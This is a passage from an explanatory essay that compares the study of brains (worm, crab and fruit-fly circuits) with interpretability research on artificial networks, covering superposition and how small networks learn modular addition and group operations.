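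The researchers had added genes that made these worms sluggish, so their neurons may behave somewhat differently from those of ordinary worms. The simulation's assumptions about timing could also be wrong, but RID's effects are hard to explain from its connections whatever timing is assumed. The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring diagram did, which suggests that they capture something real that the diagram leaves out.

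### A plan to measure everything

Haspel and colleagues propose to collect the missing data. For every neuron, they want an input-output function, a rule that gives the cell's output for any combination of inputs in any state of the animal. Automated equipment would place worms under a microscope ten at a time. Light would activate a few randomly chosen neurons while the microscope recorded the rest. One setup could test about 50,000 worms a year, which they estimate is enough to try every pair of neurons. Modellers would then combine the functions in a simulated body and see whether it crawls, feeds and lays eggs like a real worm.

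The plan relies on recordings of a few minutes, so it leaves out learning, which takes longer. It also can't test every combination of neurons, because the worm's 302 neurons form about 4.5 million groups of three alone. Researchers would have to infer the effects of most larger combinations from those of smaller ones.

Kording worked on both this proposal and the chip experiment, and the two are in some tension. The chip already had a perfect simulation, yet standard methods couldn't extract an explanation from it. Haspel and colleagues in effect treat a simulation as the starting point for an explanation. Researchers could run experiments on a simulated worm cheaply and quickly, then use the results to describe its activity in terms of decisions and memory. That could work, but the experiments would have to be better than switching off one part at a time.

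Researchers have begun modelling the worm before the data are complete. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) combines the worm's wiring, the activity of its neurons and the mechanics of its body. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers a core group of the neurons that control crawling. Without stimulation, its simulated neurons settle into a state that favours forward movement. In October 2026, an open project was still building a simulation of the whole worm, according to Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*.

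### One rhythm from many mechanisms

An earlier project, OpenWorm, had seriously attempted such a simulation without measurements of how each neuron affects the others. According to Haspel and colleagues, these effects are practically impossible to work out from the worm's behaviour, because many different settings of the neurons would produce the same behaviour. The best-known evidence for this comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters.

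A small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion drives the stomach's movements. In one of its patterns, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire in turn. The pacemaker group fires first and inhibits the other two. When the inhibition wears off, a neuron called LP fires, then a group called PY, and the cycle starts again.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set this circuit for it to work. Their model had one cell for each group and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker cell, five of LP and six of PY, which makes 150 combinations. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, giving 5⁴ × 6³, or 135,000, combinations. They simulated all 20,250,000 possible circuits (150 × 135,000).

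About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared them with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 measurements such as the length of each burst. Of these circuits, 452,516 fell within the normal range on every measurement. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and every synapse except the one from LP to PY could have any strength from zero to the maximum. The LP to PY synapse nearly always had to be weak, as it is in real animals.

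Conversely, circuits with identical synapses produced quite different rhythms if their cells differed. So even a wiring diagram with the exact strength of every synapse would not have been enough to predict what a circuit would do.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models can show how real circuits are built. But measurements from animals give the database's conclusion some support. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reported that many of the properties that matter to the circuit vary two- to six-fold. Newer models also support the conclusion. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), circuits with similar rhythms differed so much that 7 of their 15 settings covered more than 94 per cent of the allowed range.

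Averaging across animals can mislead if each animal has its own settings. Suppose a rhythm works only when two strengths multiply to 16. One crab has strengths of 2 and 8, and another has 8 and 2. The averages are 5 and 5, which multiply to 25, so a model based on them would fail even though both crabs are healthy.

None of this makes the rhythm impossible to understand. Many of the working circuits have different physical settings but may share one explanation at Marr's algorithmic level: a pacemaker inhibits the other cells, which then recover in a fixed order. Where circuits differ more deeply, researchers can tell them apart by disturbing them. Marder found that crabs' rhythms persist through large changes in temperature and acidity, but break down under extreme changes in ways that reveal hidden differences between animals.

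Researchers can also study all the working settings together. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (2020) used a trained artificial network to map which combinations of 31 settings produce the crab's rhythm, and to show how a change in one setting can make up for a change in another. A rhythm with many mechanisms takes more work to explain than a rhythm with one, but people can still describe the mechanisms and what they have in common.

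### Running the fly's wiring diagram

The adult fruit fly has roughly 500 times as many neurons as the worm, and researchers now have wiring diagrams of its brain and nerve cord. They have been able to predict more from these diagrams than the worm's example would suggest.

Minnick and colleagues describe an earlier model of the fly's brain in which the strength of each connection depends only on the number of synapses. Each simulated neuron excites or inhibits others according to the chemical its real counterpart probably releases. It adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The modellers fixed the settings in advance and didn't train the model, but it still predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions. In other work, simulations of the nerve cord identified a small circuit that generates the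 rhythm of walking.

Minnick and colleagues applied the same settings to a diagram of one female fly's brain and nerve cord, with 172,433 neurons. They chose 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour and wrote down what would count as success before testing each one. As a control, they rewired the network at random while keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether they excited or inhibited. A pathway passed only if it worked in the original network and failed in the rewired one.

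Seven of the 15 passed without any additions. In one, sugar activated a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and in another, a bitter taste suppressed that response. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2 per cent of its target's input.

Some of the failures had a clear cause. When something looms towards a fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers a jump. In the model, the giant fibre fired but the jump muscle's motor neuron didn't respond. In a real fly, direct electrical links, which the diagram omits, help join the two cells. When Minnick and colleagues added a strong enough link by hand, the motor neuron fired. Other pathways worked only when the rest of the network had some background activity.

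The model's sense of smell went wrong in a different way. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10 per cent of the cells in a layer that helps the animal learn about smells. In the model, it activated 68 per cent, and most of them stayed active after the odour was gone. To get a realistic figure, the researchers had to reduce the output of one class of neuron to 15 per cent of its original strength. A pair of cells that inhibit this layer in a real fly also excited it in the model.

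Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to a simulated body. The virtual fly walked through nine walled arenas and reached 95 per cent of the 32 odour sources. With the rewired network, it reached 18 per cent. The researchers had written the rules that turned motor neuron activity into steps, so the wiring doesn't explain the steps. But both networks used the same rules, so the difference in success came from the wiring.

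Such results can depend on how researchers prepare the data. *The cyborg fly* (2026) uses the same female fly's diagram and the same kind of simulated neuron, with a few corrections. Its mouthpart neuron responds to sugar about half as strongly as in the earlier brain model. At the highest input, that neuron fires about 91 times a second in the earlier model but fewer than two times a second in Minnick and colleagues' version. The two teams counted different numbers of neurons and synapses, which may explain part of the gap.

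A pessimist could point out that a model may predict what a fly does without helping anyone understand it. For example, Minnick and colleagues built the model and could see every connection in it, but they wrongly expected it to fail the bitter taste test. They expected this because the most direct connections from the bitter-sensing cells to the mouthpart neuron mostly excite that neuron.

But wiring diagrams have also helped people find explanations they can follow. *Connectomics and the neural basis of behaviour* (Galili, Jefferis and Costa, 2022) reviews several, including one for how flies stop avoiding a smell. A fly that has learned to link a smell with punishment avoids that smell. If the smell keeps returning without the punishment, the avoidance fades. Experiments showed that the old memory survives and the fly forms a new one that competes with it. The diagram suggested how the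 competition could work. A neuron that promotes approach has inhibitory synapses at the base of the branches that carry signals into a neuron that promotes avoidance, where it can block everything arriving along those branches.

That explanation takes a paragraph and covers one behaviour. In a map of part of the fly's brain, researchers have distinguished more than 5,200 types of neuron by shape, only about a fifth of which had been described before. A full account of the fly would contain thousands of explanations like this one and would also explain how they fit together. No one could keep all of that in mind, so an unaided person probably couldn't understand the fly's whole brain, but size alone would not make it permanently unintelligible.

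## How studying an artificial network differs from studying a brain

Most of the fly brain and most of the human brain are still unexplained, but most of the obstacles that hold neuroscientists back don't exist for artificial networks. So we can't conclude from brains that large artificial networks will stay unexplained too, even though they also consist of a great many connected units.

*What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of a conference, reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, argued there that language models are easier to study than brains, so people who can't understand the models probably can't understand brains either. The neuroscientist agreed, but added that networks differ from brains in some fundamental ways.

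### Obstacles that disappear

Olah had earlier compared the two kinds of research in a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), while admitting that he knew little about neuroscience.

Neuroscientists can record only some of an animal's neurons, and only for a limited number of stimuli. Anyone with a copy of an artificial network can read all its activations, and researchers often do so for millions of images. The recordings have no noise, and the same input gives the same activations every time. A chatbot's answers to the same question can vary, usually because the program around the network picks at random among the likely next words.

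An artificial network has none of the gaps that limit the worm's wiring diagram. Researchers can look up the weight of every connection. No neuropeptides pass between the units, and no unknown chemistry happens inside them. Whatever the network learned in training is in its weights and constants, so researchers don't have to argue about where its memories are, as Gallistel and his critics do about animals.

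Neuroscientists can't repeat an experiment exactly, because brains change and animals die. An artificial network stays the same, and researchers in different places can study identical copies. For example, Olah and his colleagues all know unit 447 in one layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, as a car detector. Neuroscientists in different laboratories can't all study the same neuron this way.

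Researchers can also set any unit to any value or change a single weight. Olah describes one team that removed trees and windows from computer-generated pictures by switching off particular units. Another team wrote a large piece of a vision network from scratch and inserted it into the original. This is close to replacing a brain region with a synthetic part, a test nobody can yet do on a living brain.

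Another technique starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to raise a unit's activation. If a whole dog's head appears, the unit probably responds to heads, but if only an ear appears, it may just detect ears. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by using an artificial network to stand in for a real neuron, but the resulting image might contain things that excite the network and not the neuron.

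Experiments on artificial networks also face few ethical limits, since researchers can switch off part of a network without surgery or animals. Olah thinks people should ask, though, whether networks might one day deserve moral consideration.

All of this depends on having the weights, which companies keep secret for many of their leading models. That secrecy is a business decision, and it doesn't affect the companies' own researchers.

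### A strange science

Complete access to a system doesn't by itself explain how it works, as the simulated microchip showed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability "the strange science" for this reason. Physicists usually start with something they can observe, such as the weather, and look for mathematics that describes it. People who study a network already have its full mathematical description, including every weight, but have to run experiments to find out what the network does.

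Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose before they could test for them. They also warn that explaining small parts may not lead to an explanation of the whole, although they think this limit can be overcome. How detailed an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing that a network is safe requires more precision than nudging its behaviour.

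Brains and artificial networks are hard to understand for some of the same reasons. Nobody designed either one from a plan. Engineers choose a network's general layout and training procedure, but nobody wrote the method it uses to solve a problem. Both have many interacting parts, so the effect of changing one part depends on what the others are doing. Both also spread a single function over many units and use the same unit for several functions.

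### Three features in two units

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, may explain why units have several functions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the theory.

Suppose a network has to record three facts about a text with only two units: whether it is in French, whether it mentions a dog and whether it is about tax. These units can have negative activations. The network gives each feature its own pair of activations:

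- French: (1, 0)
- Dog: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Tax: (−0.5, −0.87)

On a graph, these pairs are three arrows of length 1, 120 degrees apart. When a text has two of the features, the network adds their pairs. To read a feature back, it multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's pair, adds the two products and replaces a negative total with zero. The table shows the results.

| Features in the text | Activations | French reading | Dog reading | Tax reading |
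|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| French and dog | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network detects a single feature perfectly. When two are present, it identifies the right ones but at half strength, and when all three are present, it detects none. This interference matters little if the features are rare. If each occurs independently in one text out of a hundred, two or more will occur together in only about 3 texts out of 10,000.

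A researcher who looked at one unit at a time would be confused, because the first unit responds to all three features and the second unit's activation rises for dogs and falls for tax. The features are easy to find only if the researcher knows which combinations of units to look at.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn in training to store more features than they have units. *Toy models of superposition reduced*, a summary of the work, describes a network with two units and five features of differing importance. When the features were common, the network stored the two most important as arrows at right angles and did not store the rest. When they were rarer, it stored four as two pairs of opposite arrows, and when they were rarer still, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

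Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a strength of 1 also gives each neighbour a false reading of cos 72°, or 0.31. A network can remove these false readings by subtracting 0.31 from every reading, but this also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69.

Researchers usually don't know a large network's features or their directions. They often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the first network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a long list. This method assumes that each feature is rarely active and that features combine by addition. The results need careful checking. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which the directions hardly moved from their random starting points, yet the autoencoder scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several standard tests.

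Superposition occurs in toy networks, but Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis for large language models. Finding a unit with several functions doesn't prove superposition. Suppose two units represent French as (0.71, 0.71) and dog as (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles.

Many neurons in brains also respond to mixtures of things. But *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) notes that some cells, such as those that respond to faces, have strikingly similar preferences across individuals and species, which suggests that brains dedicate neurons to some important features. Whether superposition describes brain activity well is an open question. If superposition turns out to be a serious obstacle to understanding networks, engineers can try designs that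 keep features apart, which neuroscientists can't do with brains.

### What may be harder in networks

Large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights. A human brain has even more synapses, but the neural computations scientists have explained best are those of flies, whose brains are far smaller.

Some networks use the same weights in many places, so their size can overstate how much there is to study. Olah estimates that the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct units, few enough to study one by one.

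Brains may also be better organised than artificial networks. *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* points out that widespread activity uses energy, which favours keeping a computation in one part of the brain. Ordinary training does not penalise an artificial network for spreading a computation out.

Companies also replace their models quickly. In twenty years, fruit flies will still have T4 cells, but hardly anyone will be using today's language models. Researchers can keep copies of old models, but explaining them is less useful if the new ones work differently.

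Some evidence suggests that findings about one artificial network apply to others. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021), Olah reports that every vision network he had studied contained units that compare coarse and fine detail. In some of the largest networks, these units seemed to have split into more specialised types, so an explanation of one model may need revising for another.

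Artificial networks also don't share our evolutionary history. Scientists can often use what they learn about one animal's brain to understand another's, because the two inherited similar parts. Cappelen and Dever add in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that AI systems have different abilities from ours and have had nothing like a childhood.

Cappelen and Dever imagine a network that detects stop signs. A few bits of coloured tape can make such a network miss a sign that any driver would recognise, so it may instead be detecting some property of the pixels that usually, but not always, goes with stop signs. They say this property is almost certainly one that "no human mind could ever really grasp".

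That would make the property permanently unintelligible, but the only reason given is that it must involve an enormous number of relations between pixels. This would put it beyond an unaided mind, but people might still grasp it in pieces.

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they share at least some history with us. In 2024, Anthropic found a pattern of activations in its model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened the pattern, Claude steered conversations towards the bridge. The pattern matches a human concept, but that doesn't show that all of a model's concepts are human.

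### Explaining without looking inside

Cappelen and Dever question whether people need to look inside a network at all. In their main example, a bank refuses a woman named Lucie a mortgage because a network has given her a credit score of 550. The network has 10 layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections. The bank offers to show her every weight and every step of the calculation, but these wouldn't explain why she got that score.

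People have always explained what they and others do without knowing anything about the neurons involved. Cappelen and Dever conclude that explanations don't require knowledge of internal structure. They are also tempted to conclude that this knowledge is irrelevant and that looking for reasons inside a network is bound to fail. In their view, a network's output of 550 means a poor credit risk because of things outside the network, such as the human credit scores it learned to match and how banks use its results.

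The weaker conclusion is right about many everyday explanations. If the bank says that late payments lowered Lucie's score, it can check this without examining any of the network's units, by removing the late payments from her record and running the network again.

But this kind of explanation answers a different question from Gallistel's. A shopkeeper asked why the bill is 42 can reasonably answer that the items cost 27 and 15, but that doesn't reveal whether the shopkeeper carried a 1, remembered the total or counted on fingers. To find out how a brain or a network adds, researchers need to know the steps it takes.

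Even if examining a network's units is unnecessary, it can still help. For example, examining the stop sign detector's units might reveal which property it responds to before a piece of tape on a sign causes an accident.

### What language models can teach

Chomsky has a different objection. In an interview from about 2012, which ZNetwork republished, he imagined replacing a physics department with a computer that analyses endless video of the view from a window. It would predict what happens outside better than any physicist, but nobody would learn any physics from it. He said that with programs that imitate a huge collection of text, too, "you learn nothing about the language".

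Chomsky wanted linguists to look for the principles behind human language. In "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", the first word goes with "swim", although "fly" is closer. Chomsky said that human languages always work by structure, not by counting words. Experimenters taught people invented rules, such as changing the third word of a sentence. People could follow these rules, but the usual language areas of their brains apparently weren't active. A network that learned both kinds of rule equally well would not explain why human languages use only one kind.

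The interview predates today's language models, but its main point still holds. A model that predicts text is not itself a theory of language. Olah replies to people who call language models mere prediction machines that prediction can require more than it seems to. Someone who keeps improving a machine to stay in the air longer can start with springs and parachutes, but eventually the machine has to fly. Similarly, a network that predicts text well enough may have had to learn some of the structure behind it.

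Researchers might learn something by taking an artificial network apart. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes how neuroscience and machine learning have been swapping roles. Neuroscientists now rank models by how well they predict brain recordings, while some machine-learning researchers look for the mechanisms inside networks. These researchers could test whether a model links "instinctively" to "swim" by following the structure of the sentence or by a cruder shortcut. The result would apply only to the model, and linguists would still have to find out whether people do it the same way.

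## A small network that does modular addition

The best-known learned arithmetic mechanism that researchers have recovered comes from a network that does modular addition. In modular addition, you add two numbers, divide the sum by a fixed number p and keep only the remainder. Hours on a clock work this way, with p equal to 12. Seven hours after 9 o'clock it is 4 o'clock, because 9 + 7 is 16, and dividing 16 by 12 leaves 4.

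In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do addition modulo 113 and then worked out how the networks did it.

### A late jump in accuracy

Their main network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, but with only one layer. It receives two numbers and an equals sign. An attention step, which moves information between positions, brings the two numbers together at the equals sign, and 512 units process the result. The network scores each number from 0 to 112, and its answer is the number with the highest score. Going by its dimensions, it has about 227,000 weights and constants.

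The network receives the numbers as 113 unrelated labels, so it starts with no information that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network had memorised them but got most of the other pairs wrong. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs stayed low for thousands more passes, then rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Memorising the training pairs could not supply the answers to the unseen ones, so the network must have acquired a general procedure.

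### Adding by turning

If the 113 numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, each number has an angle. Adding two numbers modulo 113 then means adding their angles, because a full turn leads back to the start. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which give the number's horizontal and vertical position on the circle.

It uses several circles at once. On a circle with frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k times the usual angle, so the numbers come in a different order. The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each one, a number a has the angle A = 2πka/p, where 2π is a full turn, and b has the angle B = 2πkb/p. The network combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

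cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The fly's brain adds vectors by adding waves, but adding two angles requires multiplication. The attention step can do some of this multiplication because the weight it gives each number depends on the numbers.

The network then scores each possible answer c by adding up one cosine for each frequency:

score(c) = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

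If c is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or p. Every angle is then a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1, its highest possible value.

A smaller case shows the steps. Let p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, which leaves 2. With k = 1, each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give

cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

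sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

That point is at about 103 degrees, or two steps around the circle, which is the position of the number 2. The table lists the scores for all seven answers at the three possible frequencies.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.0** |
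| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency would be enough to pick out 2 here, but with 113 numbers the right answer may score only slightly higher than a wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, and the right answer again scores 1. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives the wrong answer a total near zero and the right answer a total of 2.

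### The evidence from weights and interventions

Nanda and colleagues first noticed the waves in the weights. Any pattern across the 113 numbers is a mixture of waves with up to 56 different frequencies, and a random pattern would have contained all 56. The weights that turn each number into activations contained only six at more than negligible strength, and later parts of the network used only five of those.

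They also compared the formula with the network's output. The network gives about 1.4 million scores across all pairs and answers, and the sum of cosines at five frequencies accounted for 95 per cent of their variation. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing those units with their formulas did not change the network's accuracy.

Then they removed frequencies from the scores. Removing any of the five made the network's error much larger, while removing any other did no harm. When they kept the five and removed everything else, the error fell by 70 per cent, so the rest seems to have been mostly noise. Four more networks, trained from different random weights, each used three or four frequencies, though not the same ones. Each network did worse than guessing when its frequencies were removed.

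The explanation also passes Marr's test of rebuilding, because a programmer can write the scoring formula in a few lines and get every sum right. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) sets out formal conditions for an explanation and confirms that this one meets them, but also reports that a simple version of the check does not fully capture the network's behaviour.

### What happens before the jump

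Once Nanda and colleagues knew the frequencies, they could look for them in earlier versions of the network. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, accuracy hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies hurt the network's performance on the training pairs more and more. The network was gradually coming to rely on the waves instead of memorised answers. The jump in accuracy came afterwards, as the memorised answers faded.

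Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which keeps shrinking all the weights during training. The wave method needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks never made the jump. Barez and colleagues report that a later account of this competition between the two methods predicted that networks could also lose their general solution, and that experiments confirmed the prediction.

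*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds the method even in networks that never make the jump to solving new sums. The networks were trained on examples with so many wrong labels that they got only 0.40 per cent of sums right. Clean networks built from the positions of the waves in these networks got 95.8 per cent right. However, the researchers had to know what kind of wave to look for.

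Researchers are also beginning to understand why different networks end up with different frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces simple networks throughout training. Each unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies, and the one that comes to dominate tends to be strong and well aligned at the start. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier work had not fully explained why training produces waves at all, since the fact that waves can represent the sum doesn't mean training has to find them.

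### A second algorithm in similar networks

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*, and found that a small change to the network could make it learn a different one. They made the attention step always give the two numbers equal weight, which stopped it from multiplying. The network still learned to add perfectly, using what they called the pizza algorithm.

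The pizza algorithm starts with the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and twice 3 is 6. The point halfway between 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, and twice 9 is 18, which is also 6 on a clock. So the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 6 lie on the line through 3 and 9. Every other answer has its own line, and the areas nearest to the lines look like slices of pizza.

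The method breaks down for opposite numbers. The point halfway between 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, which is on every line. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, but pairs that were nearly opposite still got weak scores. In the formula, the clock's cosine shrinks by a factor that depends on the distance between a and b:

score(c) = sum over k of |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

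To test this, they removed all but one circle. The altered network got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed completely for pairs of numbers certain distances apart, whereas a clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. The pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the altered network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

Clock and pizza networks both use circles, so removing frequencies would damage either kind, and that test alone can't tell them apart. Someone who mistook a pizza network for a clock would still predict all its answers correctly but would be wrong about how it computes them.

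Zhong and colleagues then varied how much freedom the attention step had. Networks with little freedom mostly learned the pizza algorithm and those with more learned the clock, with a sharp change between them. Some networks may have used both algorithms. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 per cent of deeper ones passed a strict test for arranging the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or looping curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not explain.

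### The layer that nobody had explained

Both explanations described what went into the main layer of units and what came out, but not how the units turned one into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains much of this step for pizza networks.

The layer has to double an angle, as in going from 3 to 6 on the clock. Each unit responds most strongly when the midpoint lies in a particular direction, and it favours answers at twice that angle. If the units' directions are spread evenly around the circle, adding up their effects is like estimating the area under a curve with narrow rectangles, one for each unit. For infinitely many units, the area is exactly

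∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] × cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t)

Here φ is the unit's direction, which runs once around the circle, s is half the angle of a + b, and t is the angle of c. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The result is highest when c is the right answer, because t then equals 2s. In the main network, the real units came within 3 to 5 per cent of the exact area.

Yip and colleagues also explained why the clock formula fitted the complete scores of their supposed pizza network better than the pizza formula did, accounting for 98 per cent of the variation compared with 86. Most units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave raises the score of the right answer when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza algorithm is weak. Zhong and colleagues had removed these waves when they isolated a circle, so the two results don't conflict.

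### Shuffling five objects

Modular addition is one example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of actions that can be combined and undone. Another is the 120 ways to shuffle five objects, where the task is to find the single shuffle that has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), a network trains on 40 per cent of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles and has to work out the answers for the other 8,640.

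*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the clock explanation to networks trained on shuffles. A clock network represents each number as a rotation. Similarly, a shuffling network would represent each shuffle as a matrix, a grid of numbers that can describe rotations and reflections, and then multiply the matrices. The formula based on this explanation accounted for 95 to 98 per cent of the variation in scores in four networks trained on addition with p = 113, but only 59 per cent in one trained on shuffles of five objects.

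*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. A coset is a particular kind of subset of a group, such as the 24 shuffles that move the first object to second place. On this account, a unit is inactive if the combined shuffle belongs to a particular coset, and otherwise raises the scores of the answers outside that coset. Enough such units together would leave only one answer.

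In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that each account was partly right. In networks trained to shuffle four objects, they found weights that marked the corners of a tetrahedron. Each shuffle's matrix rotates or reflects the tetrahedron, rearranging its corners. A unit that depends on where one corner goes responds the same way to every shuffle that sends that corner to the same place, which explains why the units seemed to respond to cosets.

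Their account also explains why networks learn some matrices more often than others of the same size. A circuit needs a unit for every pair of corners. For five objects, one common choice of matrices has 5 corners and so needs at least 25 units, while a rarer one has 10 corners and needs at least 100.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test of an explanation than whether it seemed convincing. They used an approach from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which applied it to networks that pick the largest of several numbers. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every input, but someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with less work.

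The proof begins with an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly. A program calculates the right answer's lead over the other answers in the ideal network, and the largest possible difference between the ideal network's scores and the real network's. If the lead is bigger than that difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five objects. Running every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and showed that all the networks were accurate. A proof based on the coset explanation could not guarantee accuracy above 0 per cent for any network. A proof based on the researchers' own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4 per cent accuracy on average. The guarantee was close to 100 per cent for about half the networks and zero for the rest. The researchers inspected the failures and found that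 many did not follow their explanation, and they claim to understand only about half the networks.

A weak guarantee doesn't prove an explanation wrong. The program has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out, and many small deviations can add up to more than the right answer's lead over the other answers. Yip and colleagues could prove only upper limits of 48 to 70 per cent on their error, which was actually 3 to 5 per cent, because they didn't know how to calculate how the units' errors cancel out.

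Interventions can also seem to support a wrong explanation. In the coset study, altering the networks produced results that fitted its explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that could not have worked that way, and the results still seemed to support the explanation. An intervention is good evidence for an explanation only if rival explanations predict a different result.

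### One algorithm behind the variants?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and deeper networks all follow one general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4 is 11. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both cosets.

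The networks do something similar with looser sets, which McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. Each set contains the numbers closest to the answer on one circle. In the example with p = 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, frequency 2 to 2, 5 and 6, and frequency 3 to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2, the answer, is in all three sets.

They tested the idea on networks with one to four layers and many values of p. In nearly all the one-layer networks, most units followed simple waves. The theory predicts that a network needs only about log p frequencies, and the counts fitted this well. When p was 66, which has exact cosets, networks tended to use frequencies that matched them.

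The common method is more general than an algorithm in Marr's sense. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write in several ways. The method predicts how many frequencies a network will use, but predicting what happens when only one circle remains still requires knowing whether the network is a clock or a pizza. The claim that the method extends to all groups is a conjecture, since the team relied on earlier work for shuffles and tested no groups between the extremes of modular addition and shuffles. They also can't explain why adding a layer makes a network use far fewer frequencies.

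### From 227,000 weights to billions

Nanda and colleagues' network shows that people can understand at least some mechanisms that emerge from training. Nobody designed its method, and its individual weights look meaningless, yet the explanation needs only trigonometry. Researchers also seem to have been capable of understanding the parts they missed at first. The main layer of the pizza network was a black box in 2023, and by the end of 2024 Yip and colleagues had largely explained it.

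But the case was unusually favourable. The task has a complete mathematical description, the network solves it with a single circuit, and a computer can test the network on every possible input in moments. Waves were already a familiar tool for describing anything that repeats. A large language model can have a million times as many weights and unlimited possible inputs, and often nobody knows in advance which mathematics would describe what it does.

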